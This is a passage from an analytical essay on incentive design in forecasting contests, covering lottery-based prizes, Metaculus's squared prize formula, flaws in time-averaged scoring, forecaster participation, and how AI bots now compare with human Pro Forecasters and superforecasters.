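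Their solution is a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. They call it ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. For a single event with n forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Give each forecaster a score of 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better and scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Start everyone with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Adjust each person's chance by comparing their score with the average score of the others:

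Chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

4. Draw the winner at random using these chances, which always add up to 1.

The table applies this to the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and faces a rival who forecasts 90%. The last two columns use the 80% belief to calculate the forecaster's overall chance of winning.

| Report | ELF chance if the event happens | ELF chance if it doesn't | Overall chance with ELF | Overall chance if the best score wins |
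|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% | 80% |

With ELF, the honest report is better for the same reason as with Metaculus's Peer score. Unlike the Peer score, ELF can't use log scores. It needs a score with limits at both ends, because otherwise its formula could give a forecaster a negative chance of winning.

For a contest with many events, ELF can pick one event at random and hold the lottery on that event alone. Honesty is still the best strategy, even if the events are closely linked. But with n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster would win a 100-person contest at most 2% of the time.

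A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event, gives each winner one point, and awards the prize to whoever has the most points. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. This version requires that the events be independent and that forecasters believe learning about one event would tell them nothing about the others.

I-ELF needs a very large number of questions to find the best forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among many hopeless ones. With 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has just under a 1% chance. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has two points on average, but about two of the 99 others can be expected to have four or more by luck.

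The number of events that I-ELF needs grows slightly faster than the number of entrants. An ordinary contest needs far fewer if everyone is honest, because the number of events grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. For 100 entrants, the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues guarantee a 95% chance of picking someone close to the best after about 1,500 events in an honest ordinary contest, and after about 440,000 with I-ELF. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events might be enough in practice. Still, I-ELF would have picked the winner almost at random in Astral Codex Ten's 2025 contest, because it would have divided 33 points among more than 4,500 people.

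Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise based on Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of machine learning algorithms. It also picks the winner partly at random, but a small change in someone's forecast can only slightly change their chance of winning. Forecasters may still misreport slightly, but a large distortion is always worse for them than some other report, whatever their rivals do. The number of events it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, as in a contest where everyone reports honestly.

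Few organisers have adopted any of these methods. One exception is Cultivate Labs, which builds the software behind Good Judgment Open. In a comment on a post that Sempere co-wrote, one of its developers said the company had tried rewards based on chance, and that they "seemed somewhat helpful". Sempere and Lawsen point out two difficulties with such rewards. If accuracy barely improves a person's odds of winning, they have little reason to work hard on a forecast. And if people value being known as the best forecaster more than the money, a lottery for the money won't stop them from exaggerating to reach the top of the ranking.

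### Metaculus's squared prizes

Metaculus tournaments can reward gambling even though they pay many people rather than only the winner, because Metaculus squares each person's total score to work out their share of the prize pool. Someone who is certain to finish with 100 points gets 100², or 10,000 units of prize share. Someone with an even chance of finishing with 0 or 200 points has the same average score, but gets either 0 or 40,000 units, an average of 20,000.

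Whether it pays to exaggerate on a real question depends on how many points a forecaster expects to earn on the others. Let T be that expected total, and let x be the change in score from exaggerating. If the questions are independent and other people's totals stay the same, then

Expected gain in prize units = 2 × T × (average of x) + (average of x²)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and everyone else has reported 80%. An honest report has a Peer score of 0. A report of 90% scores +11.8 if the event happens and −69.3 if it doesn't. For the 90% report, x averages −4.4 and x² averages about 1,072, so the expected gain from exaggerating is roughly 1,072 − 8.9T. Exaggerating is therefore better than honesty only if T is below about 121 points.

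This is why the formula is nearly harmless for good forecasters when there are many independent questions. As their expected total grows, they lose more prize money for each point they give up, while the benefit of gambling on one question stays the same. The best human in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup had 621 points in August, well above the threshold in this example. Weaker forecasters may be below it however long the tournament lasts. They also have less to fear from a bad result, because they lose no money if their total is negative, and the $50 minimum prize gives them another reason to aim for a high total.

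Exaggerating can help a forecaster at higher values of T if the questions are linked. Suppose the forecaster exaggerates in the same way on ten questions. If the questions are independent, some gambles will succeed and others will fail, and exaggerating helps only if T is below about 141. If the ten questions always have the same answer, all the gambles succeed or fail together, and exaggerating helps up to a T of about 1,200. In that extreme case, even the leading human in the summer Cup would have had a reason to exaggerate.

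Questions on AI progress are often linked. Earlier examples asked whether AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, solve a Millennium Prize Problem or out-forecast the Metaculus community. A surprisingly capable new model would make a Yes more likely on all three, and a long research slowdown would make it less likely. A forecaster could therefore bet on fast progress across a whole tournament by raising every probability a little. If progress was fast, they could finish far ahead of people who answered honestly.

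Metaculus reduces the weight of questions it considers highly correlated. If it gave each of the ten identical questions a tenth of the normal weight, they would count as one, and the threshold would fall back to 121. But this depends on the organisers noticing the correlations in advance. Correlations between questions also make it harder to identify good forecasters, however the prize works. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if its events are all copies of one another, because the extra events provide no new information.

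### The superforecaster title

A title that goes to a fixed share of forecasters is also a prize for the top places. Sempere and Lawsen describe the superforecaster title as such a prize. On Good Judgment Open, it requires more than 100 forecasts as well as a high rank. A forecaster just outside the top 2% gains from taking risks, because they lose little by falling further down the ranking. One safely inside the top 2% has a reason to hedge. The developer at Cultivate Labs wrote that prizes of this kind regularly made him worry about creating "perverse incentives".

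The requirement of 100 forecasts makes it harder to win the superforecaster title by luck, and people who hold it have done well in later contests. In Astral Codex Ten's 2022 contest, the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants. *Who Predicted 2023?* reports that the median of the 56 superforecasters in the following year's contest was at the 70th percentile. If the title had mostly gone to lucky gamblers, their median should have been close to the 50th percentile. These results are good evidence of skill, at least among the superforecasters who chose to enter, but skilled forecasters may also have exaggerated their forecasts while competing for the title.

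### What contestants have done

The best-documented case of strategic forecasting comes from a yearly contest on the data science site Kaggle, where competitors predict the probability that each team would beat each other team in the US college basketball championship. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what the other competitors were likely to submit. He then simulated the championship and the contest 10,000 times to find the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

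In a Kaggle interview reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that his plain forecasts would have had a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared with 25% for his optimised submission. That submission consisted of two entries, which the rules allowed, so some of the improvement may have come from the second entry. Witkowski and colleagues see a further problem with such behaviour, because forecasters who spend time predicting their rivals have less time to predict the event.

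Other competitors used simpler methods. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341 in the 2015 contest, reported that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had manually changed their predictions for a few games. We would expect this if many teams were gambling, though Arfa gave no count. The contest has since grown to 3,485 entries in 2026 (LaRock, 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*), so an honest entry now has far more rivals to beat.

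Astral Codex Ten's 2022 contest had 71 questions and 508 entrants, and two of the most successful entrants said that they had misreported on purpose. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* that he looked for outcomes that were more likely than other entrants realised and that few of them would predict. He thought that people were underestimating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on several of these questions than he would have given on each one alone. He thought his forecasts would have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded, but he accepted this risk "since last place was no worse than second".

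Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, used his pseudonym to admit that he was being deliberately overconfident. The entry form stated that there was no strategic advantage in giving anything but honest predictions. Stein-Perlman replied that this was false for someone who cared only about the chance of doing very well, and added that he would have been honest if the organiser, Scott Alexander, had simply asked. The large number of questions didn't stop either Stein-Perlman or Kupyn from misreporting. Kupyn's strategy depended on linked questions, and someone could also use it in a tournament about AI.

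These accounts come mostly from people who did well, and nobody knows how many others tried the same thing and failed. They show that some skilled forecasters do respond to prizes as the theory predicts, even when the prize is only the "eternal glory" that Alexander promised the winner.

### Can exaggeration make the crowd more accurate?

Exaggeration by individuals can improve their combined forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, modelled a contest in which the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the true value of a quantity. Each forecaster has some information that everyone shares and some that is private. To stand out from their rivals, forecasters give too much weight to their private information. In this model, the average of these forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones.

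Suppose the shared evidence points to a value of 50, while the private evidence of 100 people points to 70 on average. If each person considers the two equally reliable, their honest forecasts will average around 60. But if the errors in their private evidence are independent, that evidence is much more reliable when combined, so the best estimate is close to 70. If everyone gives extra weight to their private evidence and the crowd's average rises to 65, it gets closer to that estimate.

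A platform can get the same benefit without encouraging anyone to misreport. It can average honest forecasts and then move the result further from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Witkowski and colleagues note that methods of this kind consistently beat simple averages in practice. The developer at Cultivate Labs found that basic extremizing improved the crowd's Brier score, even when forecasters could see the crowd forecast before making their own.

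The argument also depends on what forecasters exaggerate. In the model, they all overstate private information that is useful to the crowd. Kupyn instead made a linked bet on one scenario, and Landgraf adjusted his forecasts to what he expected his rivals to submit. If many people in an AI tournament bet on the same dramatic scenario, their errors won't cancel out when a platform combines their forecasts. Readers could correct for this only if they knew roughly how many forecasters had done it and in which direction.

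## Can the timing of a question reward a false probability?

Even forecasters who care only about their expected score can have a reason to misreport when a question can resolve Yes early but can't resolve No until its deadline. Many questions about AI work this way. For example, the policy platform that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the general public in 2023. A platform has to decide how much the first weeks' forecasts count if such a question resolves early, and one natural choice rewards exaggeration.

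### Scores averaged over time

Forecasters change their minds as news arrives, so a platform has to turn a series of forecasts into one score. If it counted only the last forecast, people could score well by waiting until the answer was nearly certain. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open therefore average each person's score over time.

Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. Their daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The first day scores zero because they have no forecast yet, and the fourth day scores the same as the third because their 70% forecast still applies.

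Metaculus introduced this method in October 2016 to reward people for forecasting early and for being right for as long as possible. The drawback, according to Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), is that a last-minute forecast has very little effect on the score.

### How an early Yes distorts the average

In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged scores over only the days a question was open. If a question planned for 100 days resolved after 10, someone who had forecast on all 10 days was credited with 100% participation. Sempere and Lawsen proved that averaging this way made the scoring rule improper.

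In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and no chance of happening later. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes and the Brier score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the penalty of p² applies to only 2 of the 52 weeks, and the other 50 weeks have a perfect score of zero. Therefore

Expected score = 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

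Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.0346 × p. This gives p = 0.1/0.1346, or 74%. The forecaster believes the chance is 10% but does best by reporting 74%. (Good Judgment Open doubles its Brier scores and subtracts the crowd's, but neither step changes the best report.)

The same thing happens on a longer question about AI. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will reach some milestone within two years, and a forecaster sees a 10% chance of this in the first month and none after that. The first month makes up the whole score if the answer is Yes, but only 1/24 of it if the answer is No. The best report for that month is

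p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/24) = 0.1/0.1375 = 73%

Exaggerating to 73% cuts the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.081 to 0.027, a far larger gain than most contestants could get by gambling on one question for a prize. Reporting 73% would also be best under a log score, because the problem comes from how much the first month counts, not from the formula used to score each day.

The distortion can be even greater when the early period is shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and none afterwards, the best report for that day is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1% as 1 in their formula.

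This flaw also affects the evidence for extremizing crowd forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 60% chance of happening at the halfway point of a question and no chance after that. Raising the forecast for the first half from 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150 under the flawed rule, but the same change would worsen an ordinary Brier score from 0.240 to 0.263. Some of the apparent benefit of extremizing in the US intelligence tournament could therefore have come from the scoring rule, although Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small. They also think the Good Judgment Project would have won anyway, since it reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

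Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem with the tournament's organisers, but other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment also said that its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

Good Judgment does not appear to have announced a change to the public site's rule since 2021, so the flaw may still be there. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used the same company's software, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) doesn't explain how the initiative treated early resolutions. The initiative let people quit a question and receive no scores for later days. If the flaw remained, forecasters could have exploited it by entering a high probability for a month and then quitting.

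### Metaculus's remedy and its cost

Metaculus avoids the flaw by fixing the weight of each day in advance. If a question resolves early, every day between the resolution and the planned close counts as a score of zero. Metaculus calls this score truncation, and Sempere and Lawsen recommend an equivalent change for Good Judgment Open. In the two-year AI example, the first month now counts for 1/24 of the score whether the answer is Yes or No:

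Expected score = (1/24) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

The part in brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, so the best report is 10% again. The table compares the two methods.

| Report in the first month | Expected Brier score, averaged over open days only | Expected Brier score, averaged over all planned days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| 73% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
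| 95% | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The drawback of truncation is that forecasters earn few points for correctly predicting fast progress. Suppose someone puts 90% on the milestone and it arrives at the end of the first month. Their Baseline score for that month is +85, but averaging it with 23 months of zeros reduces it to +3.5. A forecaster who reports 10% for the full two years gets +85 if the milestone doesn't arrive in that time. In each case the forecaster gave a 90% probability to what happened, but the one who predicted slow progress gets 24 times as many points.

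A forecaster who misses an early breakthrough also loses few points. A forecast of 10% normally scores −232 if the event happens, but truncation shrinks this to about −10. Reporting one's true probability is still the best strategy, but forecasters have little reason to spend hours investigating whether a breakthrough is imminent. Rankings that add up these scores, such as the Baseline leaderboard, also reveal little about who is good at foreseeing breakthroughs. There is some justification for the small scores, since a forecaster who was right about fast progress had a forecast standing for only a month and can spend the other 23 months on other questions.

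New users are often surprised to receive a small score for a correct forecast. According to Sempere and Lawsen, this happened so often that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ.

### Do forecasters respond to the timing?

Sempere and Lawsen give one example from Good Judgment Open, which asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They considered the crowd's early probabilities far too high, as we would expect if forecasters were responding to the flaw. Prayut stayed in office. He had been in power for 2,346 days when the question opened, and a simple rule based only on that record gives about a 7% chance of his leaving in the next 182 days.

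This is weak evidence because it is a single question that Sempere and Lawsen chose as an illustration. There were also large protests against Prayut when the question opened, so forecasters may honestly have thought he would lose power. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone exaggerated on purpose. They suggest that forecasters may treat a flawed score as feedback and learn from it, or those who happen to give high early probabilities may rise in the rankings.

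A forecaster can also prefer an early Yes because the points arrive sooner. On Foretell, yagudin, a forecaster in the top 1%, commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, but a No was years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

Truncation doesn't remove this incentive, because it changes how many points people get but not when they get them. Suppose someone values points next month twice as much as points in two years. In the AI example, they would give the 10% chance of a Yes double weight, so their best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

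The best evidence that this matters comes from Metaculus. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared 798 questions that could resolve Yes early but No only at the end with 775 questions whose answers were due on a fixed date, such as the date of an election. The 202 forecasters they studied had each made many forecasts on both kinds of question. Events that happened 70% of the time had received forecasts of about 70% on the fixed-date questions and about 79% on the questions that could resolve Yes early.

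The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's two sets of forecasts, so it doesn't come from different people choosing different questions. It also remained when they gave the two sets a similar mix of topics. The flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule is unlikely to be the cause, because Metaculus said in 2016 that its new scoring system had fixed a concern about early resolutions. But many forecasters were surprised by their small scores, so some may not have understood the fix.

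Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience, but they can't rule out a cognitive bias that makes people overestimate how often wars start, leaders resign or technologies arrive by a deadline. To separate the explanations, they looked at 197 questions that could resolve No early but Yes only at the end, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. An impatient forecaster should report too low a probability on these questions, and the forecasts were lower on average than on fixed-date questions. This supports their explanation, but the pattern was less clear, and most of these questions were about sports and other competitions.

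The results may not carry over directly to AI. Only 3% of the forecasts on questions that could resolve Yes early were about AI, and half of all forecasts in the study were made within 118 days of the answer. Hoga and Lehmann expect impatience to matter more over longer periods, but they couldn't measure this. The difference between early-Yes and fixed-date questions was also small for unlikely events. For events that happen 10% of the time, their fitted model gives average forecasts of about 15% on the former and 14% on the latter. A low published probability of an AI breakthrough may therefore be less inflated than a high one.

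### Scoring forecasts at a fixed time

A platform can also score only the forecast a person has standing at one chosen moment. Metaculus calls this a spot score and, by default, uses the moment when it reveals the crowd forecast. In the two-year AI example, the best report is again 10%, because the forecast has the same weight whenever the question resolves. Someone who reported 90% would also keep the full +85 if the milestone arrived in the first month.

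But a spot score gives people no reason to update their forecasts later. If a much better AI model comes out in the second month, the crowd forecast may not reflect it. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 contest, with its single deadline in January, has this problem, though Metaculus's leaderboards still give people some reason to update.

As a compromise, the platform that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative scored each month's forecasts separately on some questions about the next six months, such as whether Iran would attack US forces. This gives people a reason to return every month, and an early Yes can distort the weights only within a single month.

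With all of these methods, people still learn sooner that they were right if the event happens early. Hoga and Lehmann therefore prefer to ask whether something will have happened by a fixed date, and to give out all rewards on that date. An AI question might ask whether a system will have reached a milestone by 1 January 2028, and a forecaster who was proved right in 2026 would wait until 2028 for the points. But people may lose interest if the date is far away. A platform would also need to ask about many dates to find out when forecasters expect the milestone, and it can't stop forecasters from gaining a reputation as soon as the event happens.

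A platform can instead ask for a date and score it at a fixed cut-off, even if the event hasn't happened yet. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, developed such methods at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which forecasts when rivers will flood over the next seven days. Their methods treat every date after the cut-off as the cut-off. The researchers proved that this gives forecasters a reason to report their median date honestly, but that no score of this kind can do the same for their average date, because the average depends on how late the event might come. If a platform scored AI forecasts in 2030 and the milestone hadn't been reached, a median of 2031 and a median of 2080 would get the same score.

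## Who takes part, and do rewards bring more effort?

A larger prize can improve a platform's forecasts by attracting more or better forecasters, steering them towards certain questions, or making each of them work harder. These effects are easy to confuse. If a tournament doubles its prize pool and the crowd forecast improves, the money may have attracted a few very good newcomers without making the regular forecasters work harder.

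### How many people join

Few people who enter a tournament answer most of its questions. The spring 2026 Metaculus Cup had 1,130 human entrants, but only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

| Metaculus Cup | Human entrants | Forecast on more than 75% of questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 | 9.3% |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 | 7.8% |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | 4.8% |

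Between fall and spring, the Cup gained 591 entrants but only 12 regulars. The prize formula gives casual entrants little reason to stay. It squares each person's total score, so someone with a tenth of the leader's total earns a hundredth of the leader's prize. With a $5,000 pool, that share is always below the $50 minimum.

Publicity may matter more than money for attracting people. The popular blog Astral Codex Ten promoted its 2025 contest, which drew about four times as many people as the spring Cup. Its 2022 contest attracted hundreds of people without offering money.

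Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament offered $50,000, ten times the Cup's current pool, but Sempere and Lawsen report that it had very few forecasts in its first round. The organisers then required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds, which gets more work from participants but gives other people no reason to join.

The choice of score can also put people off. Metaculus used to compare tournament forecasters with the crowd forecast, which is very hard to beat, so most of them had negative scores. Metaculus found that this demoralised many people and discouraged them from taking part, though it gave no figures.

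Skipping questions could also be a sensible response to such a score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two people forecast 70% and 90%. The crowd forecast, halfway between them, is 80%. Each person's expected Brier score is worse than the crowd's by 0.1², or 0.01, so both would do better to skip the question and score zero. If the platform compares them with each other instead, their expected scores are equal. The Peer score, which replaced the old one, compares forecasters with each other.

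It is harder to say whether people avoid AI questions with distant answers. On Metaculus, 109 people had forecast the highest score any AI model would have on a general index of ability at the end of August 2026. Only 18 had forecast how many leading AI companies would mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034. People may prefer questions with earlier rewards, but the second topic is more obscure, and older questions have had more time to attract forecasters. A fair test would compare questions on the same topic that opened together but had different deadlines.

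### Which questions people answer

As an earlier example showed, ranking people by their average Brier score gives them a reason to avoid uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen's proof of the general rule has three steps:

1. Suppose someone has an average score of A over n questions and scores s on the next one. Their new average is (nA + s)/(n + 1), which is worse than A whenever s is worse than A.
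2. If they know the true probability q and report it, their expected score on the next question is q(1 − q).
3. Write their current average as p(1 − p), where p is below 50%. The quantity q(1 − q) rises steadily until q reaches 50% and then falls in the same way. It is therefore higher than p(1 − p) for every q between p and 1 − p, and answering any such question should make their average worse.

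Sempere and Lawsen also prove that a forecaster with an average score of b² will make it worse, whatever happens, by reporting any probability between b and 1 − b. If the average is 0.16, then b is 0.4. A forecast of 45% scores 0.2025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.3025 if it does, and both are worse than 0.16. So a forecaster with a record this good can't say that a question is close to a coin toss without making their average worse.

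Comparing people with the crowd doesn't solve the problem if the platform still takes an average. Suppose a forecaster on Good Judgment Open has beaten the crowd by 0.05 on average over 20 questions, which Sempere and Lawsen consider typical of a good forecaster. The crowd gives an event a 5% chance, and the forecaster knows it won't happen. If they report 0%, they beat the crowd by only 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, on the site's doubled scale, which lowers their average.

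| Relative Brier score (lower is better) | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.0500 | −0.0479 |
| Sum | −1.000 | −1.005 |

The forecaster was right and improved on the crowd, but their average got worse. Their sum got better.

Adding up relative scores works because the difficulty of the question cancels out. Let c be the crowd forecast. The crowd's expected Brier score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), by the same formula as for any other forecast. Someone who knows q and reports it therefore has an expected relative score of

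q(1 − q) − [(c − q)² + q(1 − q)] = −(c − q)²

This is never positive, so answering can't hurt their expected total, however uncertain the event is. They also gain most where the crowd is furthest from the truth, where the platform most needs their help. Foretell used sums of this kind. But a sum also rewards people for answering as many questions as they can, including ones they know nothing about, where they can copy the crowd.

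Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their Peer scores, so a bot with a high average can rank low if it answers few questions. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, which had 297 scored questions, winstonBot had a top-five average but answered only 137 questions and placed 21st. Another bot with a top-five average answered 51 questions and placed 41st. With so few answers, it is hard to tell whether these bots were excellent forecasters or just lucky.

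The Peer leaderboard for people is a compromise between an average and a sum. When Metaculus tried a plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. These winners were probably lucky too, since an average over 35 questions varies much more than one over 300. Metaculus therefore chose to count missing questions as zeros, and its minimum for total coverage has the same effect.

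Metaculus acknowledged that forecasters who have answered enough questions still have a reason to be choosy about which others they answer. One of its ideas was to let people exclude a question from their average if they chose to do so before their first forecast on it. They could then share an opinion on a very uncertain question without risking their rank.

A platform can also pay people to answer nearly every question. Under the Social Science Prediction Platform's 80% rule, a panel member given 20 studies can skip only four. The accuracy bonus goes to the top half of those who complete a year, so a member who wants it might skip the four studies that look hardest. Even so, panel members have much less freedom to choose questions than most forecasters on an open site.

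### How hard people work

Platforms rarely pay similar people different amounts, so it is difficult to tell whether pay increases effort. On LEAP, superforecasters earn half as much per survey as experts but spend about twice as long on each one. The median time works out to 15 to 18 minutes per question for superforecasters and about seven to nine for experts.

The difference in effort between the superforecasters and the experts reflects who they are more than the effect of the fees. Superforecasters have already spent years forecasting, often for very little money, and the experts have other demanding jobs. The difference therefore doesn't show that people work harder when they earn less.

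Experiments that vary the pay avoid this problem. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in which people earned nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, though it usually made the results less variable. Higher pay often improved performance in judgement tasks where trying harder helps.

Forecasting is partly a task of this kind. With an extra hour, a forecaster can look up how often similar events have happened, but no amount of work will reveal the date of a scientific breakthrough. Tournament forecasters also have to keep returning for months, unlike participants in a short laboratory task, so pay might do more to keep them updating their forecasts than to improve any single estimate. The randomised study of reciprocal scoring, which also had an unrewarded group, tests the effect of rewards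 on forecasters more directly.

The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a flat amount and, in controlled comparisons, improved their accuracy without paying them more. Less than an hour of training a year made them about 10% more accurate, and working in teams added about another 10%. The project also put its superforecasters together in teams, which wrote more and longer comments than other teams and did better than expected from their members' individual records. The superforecaster title may have motivated them, but they also had better teammates, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

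In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared forecasts of 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people traded with real money, and NewsFutures, where they used play money. The favourites on both sites won about two-thirds of the games, and any difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason real money gave no clear advantage is that people could build up a large balance on NewsFutures only by trading well, so the traders with the most influence had good records, whereas anyone could bring a lot of money to TradeSports.

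Two years later, Rosenbloom and Notz found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. Play money may work unusually well for sport, because fans follow it closely without being paid. Neither study assigned traders to the markets at random, so real money may have attracted better-informed people rather than making the same people try harder. Markets on football games also settle within days. A trader on a ten-year AI question has to leave money tied up for much longer, so we can't learn much about that kind of market from these results.

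### AI systems as contestants

Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes for bots, according to its *FutureEval*, or nearly 12 times as much as for three seasons of the Cup. Besides the main tournament each season, bots can enter a smaller contest every two weeks with $1,000 in prizes. The number of bots in the main tournament rose from 173 in spring 2026 to 274 in summer. Metaculus runs some of these bots itself, including 62 of those in spring, to compare AI models, and they can't win prizes.

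A good bot doesn't require a professional team. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after its fall 2025 tournament and found almost no correlation between the time they spent and their bot's score. Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. Some effort did matter, since everyone who reported at least 80 hours won money and most of those who won nothing had spent very little time. The best bots cost their makers about $1.40 per question to run, or about $420 for 300 questions.

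Bots have improved quickly against the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten of its Pro Forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't join the team because of lucky forecasts on the questions being compared. The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pros, where zero is a tie.

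| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores are differences between log scores, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they put 50% on the outcome that happened and the Pros put 61% on it. They would score −0.26 if the Pros instead put only 50.1% on it. Wilson (2026) calculated in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time.

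The best individual people were still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Bots and members of the public answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. AI systems took the top two places that summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) noted that an AI had never won the Cup before.

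A Cup ranking is weaker evidence than the team comparison, partly because, as Alexander points out, luck has a large effect over about 50 questions. The Cup also rewards answering more questions. In the spring, a simple bot run by Metaculus ranked 33rd both among all 1,130 entrants and among the 54 regulars, so it beat all of the more than 1,000 people who had answered fewer questions but lost to most of the regulars.

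Bots can also keep their forecasts up to date more easily than people, since they can check the news on every question each morning. Metaculus worries that when it averages scores over time, people with good judgement can score poorly because they were too busy to update. The comparison with the Pros is better evidence about judgement because it scores each forecast at a single moment.

Attracting more bots doesn't necessarily improve their combined forecast. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten. A platform that uses prizes to attract a large crowd therefore also needs a way to identify the good forecasters.

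Extra entrants can distort the scores. Sempere and Lawsen describe how someone could make their main account look better by entering bad forecasts from many other accounts. The Peer score has this weakness because it compares each person with the average of the others. Cheap bots make such a scheme easier to run, though Sempere and Lawsen report no case of it.

ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results to Metaculus's. It scores AI systems against superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two were probably level.

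In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, raises three objections to the benchmark. The superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024, so ForecastBench has to adjust for differences in difficulty between those questions and the ones AI systems have answered since. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where plenty of data is available. And because developers test new systems every two weeks, one may eventually pass the superforecasters by luck.

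The first and last of these objections have little force against Metaculus's team comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season and Metaculus picks the bots beforehand. But *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, also objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, and that does apply. A tie on questions that settle within a few months doesn't show whether bots would match people or do worse at forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2035. Good Judgment says its own client work hasn't found AI systems equal to superforecasters, but admits that the sample is small.

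### What a human prize pool still buys

For short questions with plenty of public information, it is now hard to justify a human prize pool on accuracy alone. LEAP's fees work out to about $14 to $17 per question for a superforecaster and $28 to $33 for an expert. For the superforecaster's fee, a platform could run about ten leading bots on a question. This comparison is rough because LEAP's questions are harder and ask for written reasoning.

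A prize pool for human forecasters might not buy human forecasts, since entrants may use AI. In an experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made them 24% to 28% more accurate. An entrant could also run a bot privately and type in its answers. The platform would then pay that person a prize for a forecast it could have bought for a dollar or two, and their rank would depend more on their software than on their judgement, which matters to anyone who recruits forecasters from the leaderboards.

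Organisers could still pay people to set a standard for measuring bots. Metaculus asked its Pros to answer only 99 of the 297 questions in its spring bot tournament, and that was enough to show how much the gap between Pros and bots had narrowed. Setting a standard requires a small group of forecasters with proven records who do their own work, so paying them fees suits the task better than running an open contest with a thousand casual entrants.

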